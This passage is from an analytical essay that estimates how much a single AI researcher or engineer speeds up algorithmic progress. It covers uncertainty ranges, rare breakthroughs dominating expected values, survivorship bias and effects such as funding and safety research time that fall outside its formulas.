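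Even a correct estimate will soon be out of date. If staff keeps growing by 140 per cent a year, 17.5 minutes will fall to about 7 minutes after one year.

The lowest elasticity combines a small labour share (one tenth) with a heavy parallel penalty (λ = 0.4). The highest comes from the most optimistic answer Forethought's interviewers heard about the effect of adding labour.

A penalty that heavy is plausible. A forecaster who helped write a scenario of very rapid AI progress allowed that 330,000 AI researchers working in parallel might be only 50 times as fast as 100 of them. That is 3,300 times as many researchers, so λ would be 0.48. Epoch AI adds that the penalty may change, because better technology can help a large field use more research effort at once. If so, an elasticity estimated from past data will be out of date for companies that coordinate thousands of agents.

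In both halves of the table, the input with the largest ratio describes the researcher, while most of the others describe the field or the problem. A researcher who wants to know her own effect would learn more from finding out whether she is exceptional than from an exact count of AI researchers. But relative productivity is also among the hardest inputs to measure. METR notes that even a controlled comparison of the same researchers with and without AI help is very difficult to run well.

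Changing one input at a time understates the total uncertainty, but combining all the worst cases overstates it. If the engineer has average productivity, multiplying the other three headcount ratios gives a gap of almost a thousandfold between the lowest and highest answers. But all three guesses are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction.

If each range covers 90 per cent of the possibilities, the errors are independent, and their logarithms follow bell curves, the combined 90 per cent range runs from about 40 seconds to 35 minutes, with a middle value of just under 5 minutes. The 17.5-minute figure is towards the upper end because it assumes that nobody replaces her and that researchers working in parallel never slow each other down.

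### Averages that rare successes dominate

The middle estimate for the engineer is 5 minutes, but the average is about 10 because a few combinations of a small field, high elasticity and little replacement give much larger results. Her effect is more likely than not below 5 minutes, but 10 is the right figure for comparing expected effects.

The difference is extreme for the researcher looking for a new direction. She has a 1 per cent chance of opening one in any given year, so her most likely effect by this measure is zero, and the average of 0.7 days comes entirely from the rare year in which she succeeds. Even a group of 100 researchers with the same chance would have a 37 per cent probability of opening no new direction in a year, and a developer that watched them for only that year could easily conclude that they were useless.

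New directions also differ in size. Suppose her 1 per cent chance consists of a 0.9 per cent chance of a minor direction and a 0.1 per cent chance of one as important as the Transformer. If the minor direction has a six-month lead and 5 per cent of progress depends on it, it is worth 9 days. If the major one has a three-year lead and 72 per cent of progress depends on it, it is worth 788 days. Her expected effect is then 0.87 days, and about nine tenths of it comes from the 0.1 per cent chance of a major direction.

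The estimate therefore depends on a probability that nobody can check. If the chance of the major direction were one in 10,000, her expected effect would fall to about four hours. Neither her colleagues nor anyone studying her work so far could tell which probability was right.

A study of famous researchers has the opposite problem, because it starts with the people who succeeded. If 100 researchers each have a 1 per cent chance of success in a year, about one of them succeeds in a typical year, and a profile of her will describe a year of work that moved algorithms forward by 73 days. The profile will leave out the other 99 researchers' work, although nobody knew beforehand who would succeed. A newcomer as able as the winner should expect to move algorithms forward by 0.7 days in a year. A newcomer with only the average chance should expect 42 minutes at most, about 1/2,500 of what the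 winner achieved.

People who estimate the value of a new research organisation can make the same mistake. In one discussion of such estimates, someone suggested budgeting for several attempts for every project that succeeds. If one new team in five produces anything useful, the cost of a success includes the cost of the other four teams, and the expected effect of joining a team before anyone knows whether it will succeed is an average over all five.

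A winner may also overestimate her own lead, because she knows little about the people close behind her. If she believes her lead was three years when it was six months, she overstates her effect sixfold.

### Effects outside the formulas

Both formulas cover algorithmic progress and assume that everyone else acts as before. That is reasonable for the average engineer but less so for anyone famous enough for rivals or investors to notice.

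A researcher's discovery at one company rarely stays there. Epoch AI lists gossip, job moves and reconstruction from public information as ways ideas could reach companies with less compute. A rival that gets an idea this way saves the cost of finding it and can spend the money on chips. But a developer that expects rivals to copy its results may do less research, or share less of it. The formulas leave out both responses, and it isn't obvious which is larger.

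Funding could easily matter more than anything in the formulas. Suppose a demonstration persuades investors to pay for 10 per cent more training compute at the leading developer. If compute and algorithms are interchangeable, the best systems move ahead by about 13 days, the same gain that 2,600 average researchers produce in a year. Even a small share of the credit for that decision would outweigh a researcher's technical work. But most demonstrations don't change any investor's mind, and the money might have come a few months later anyway.

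The formulas also leave out effects on safety research, which can be positive or negative. A coding tool that saves time for capabilities researchers also saves time for safety researchers. Some people describe the time before advanced AI as a resource that companies use up when they speed up progress, but it is unclear whether every month is equally useful. If safety researchers could do little of value before they had large language models to study, getting those models a month earlier took away less than a month of useful research time. An estimate in days measures only the change in date, not how well anyone used the time.

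A researcher can also change what other people believe about a problem. If she shows that a neglected method works, rivals who would not have tried it for years may start the same week, which speeds up progress beyond what her own results contribute. If a respected researcher tries a promising method badly and others give up on it, she delays the field, but the direction formula gives her an effect of zero for that year.
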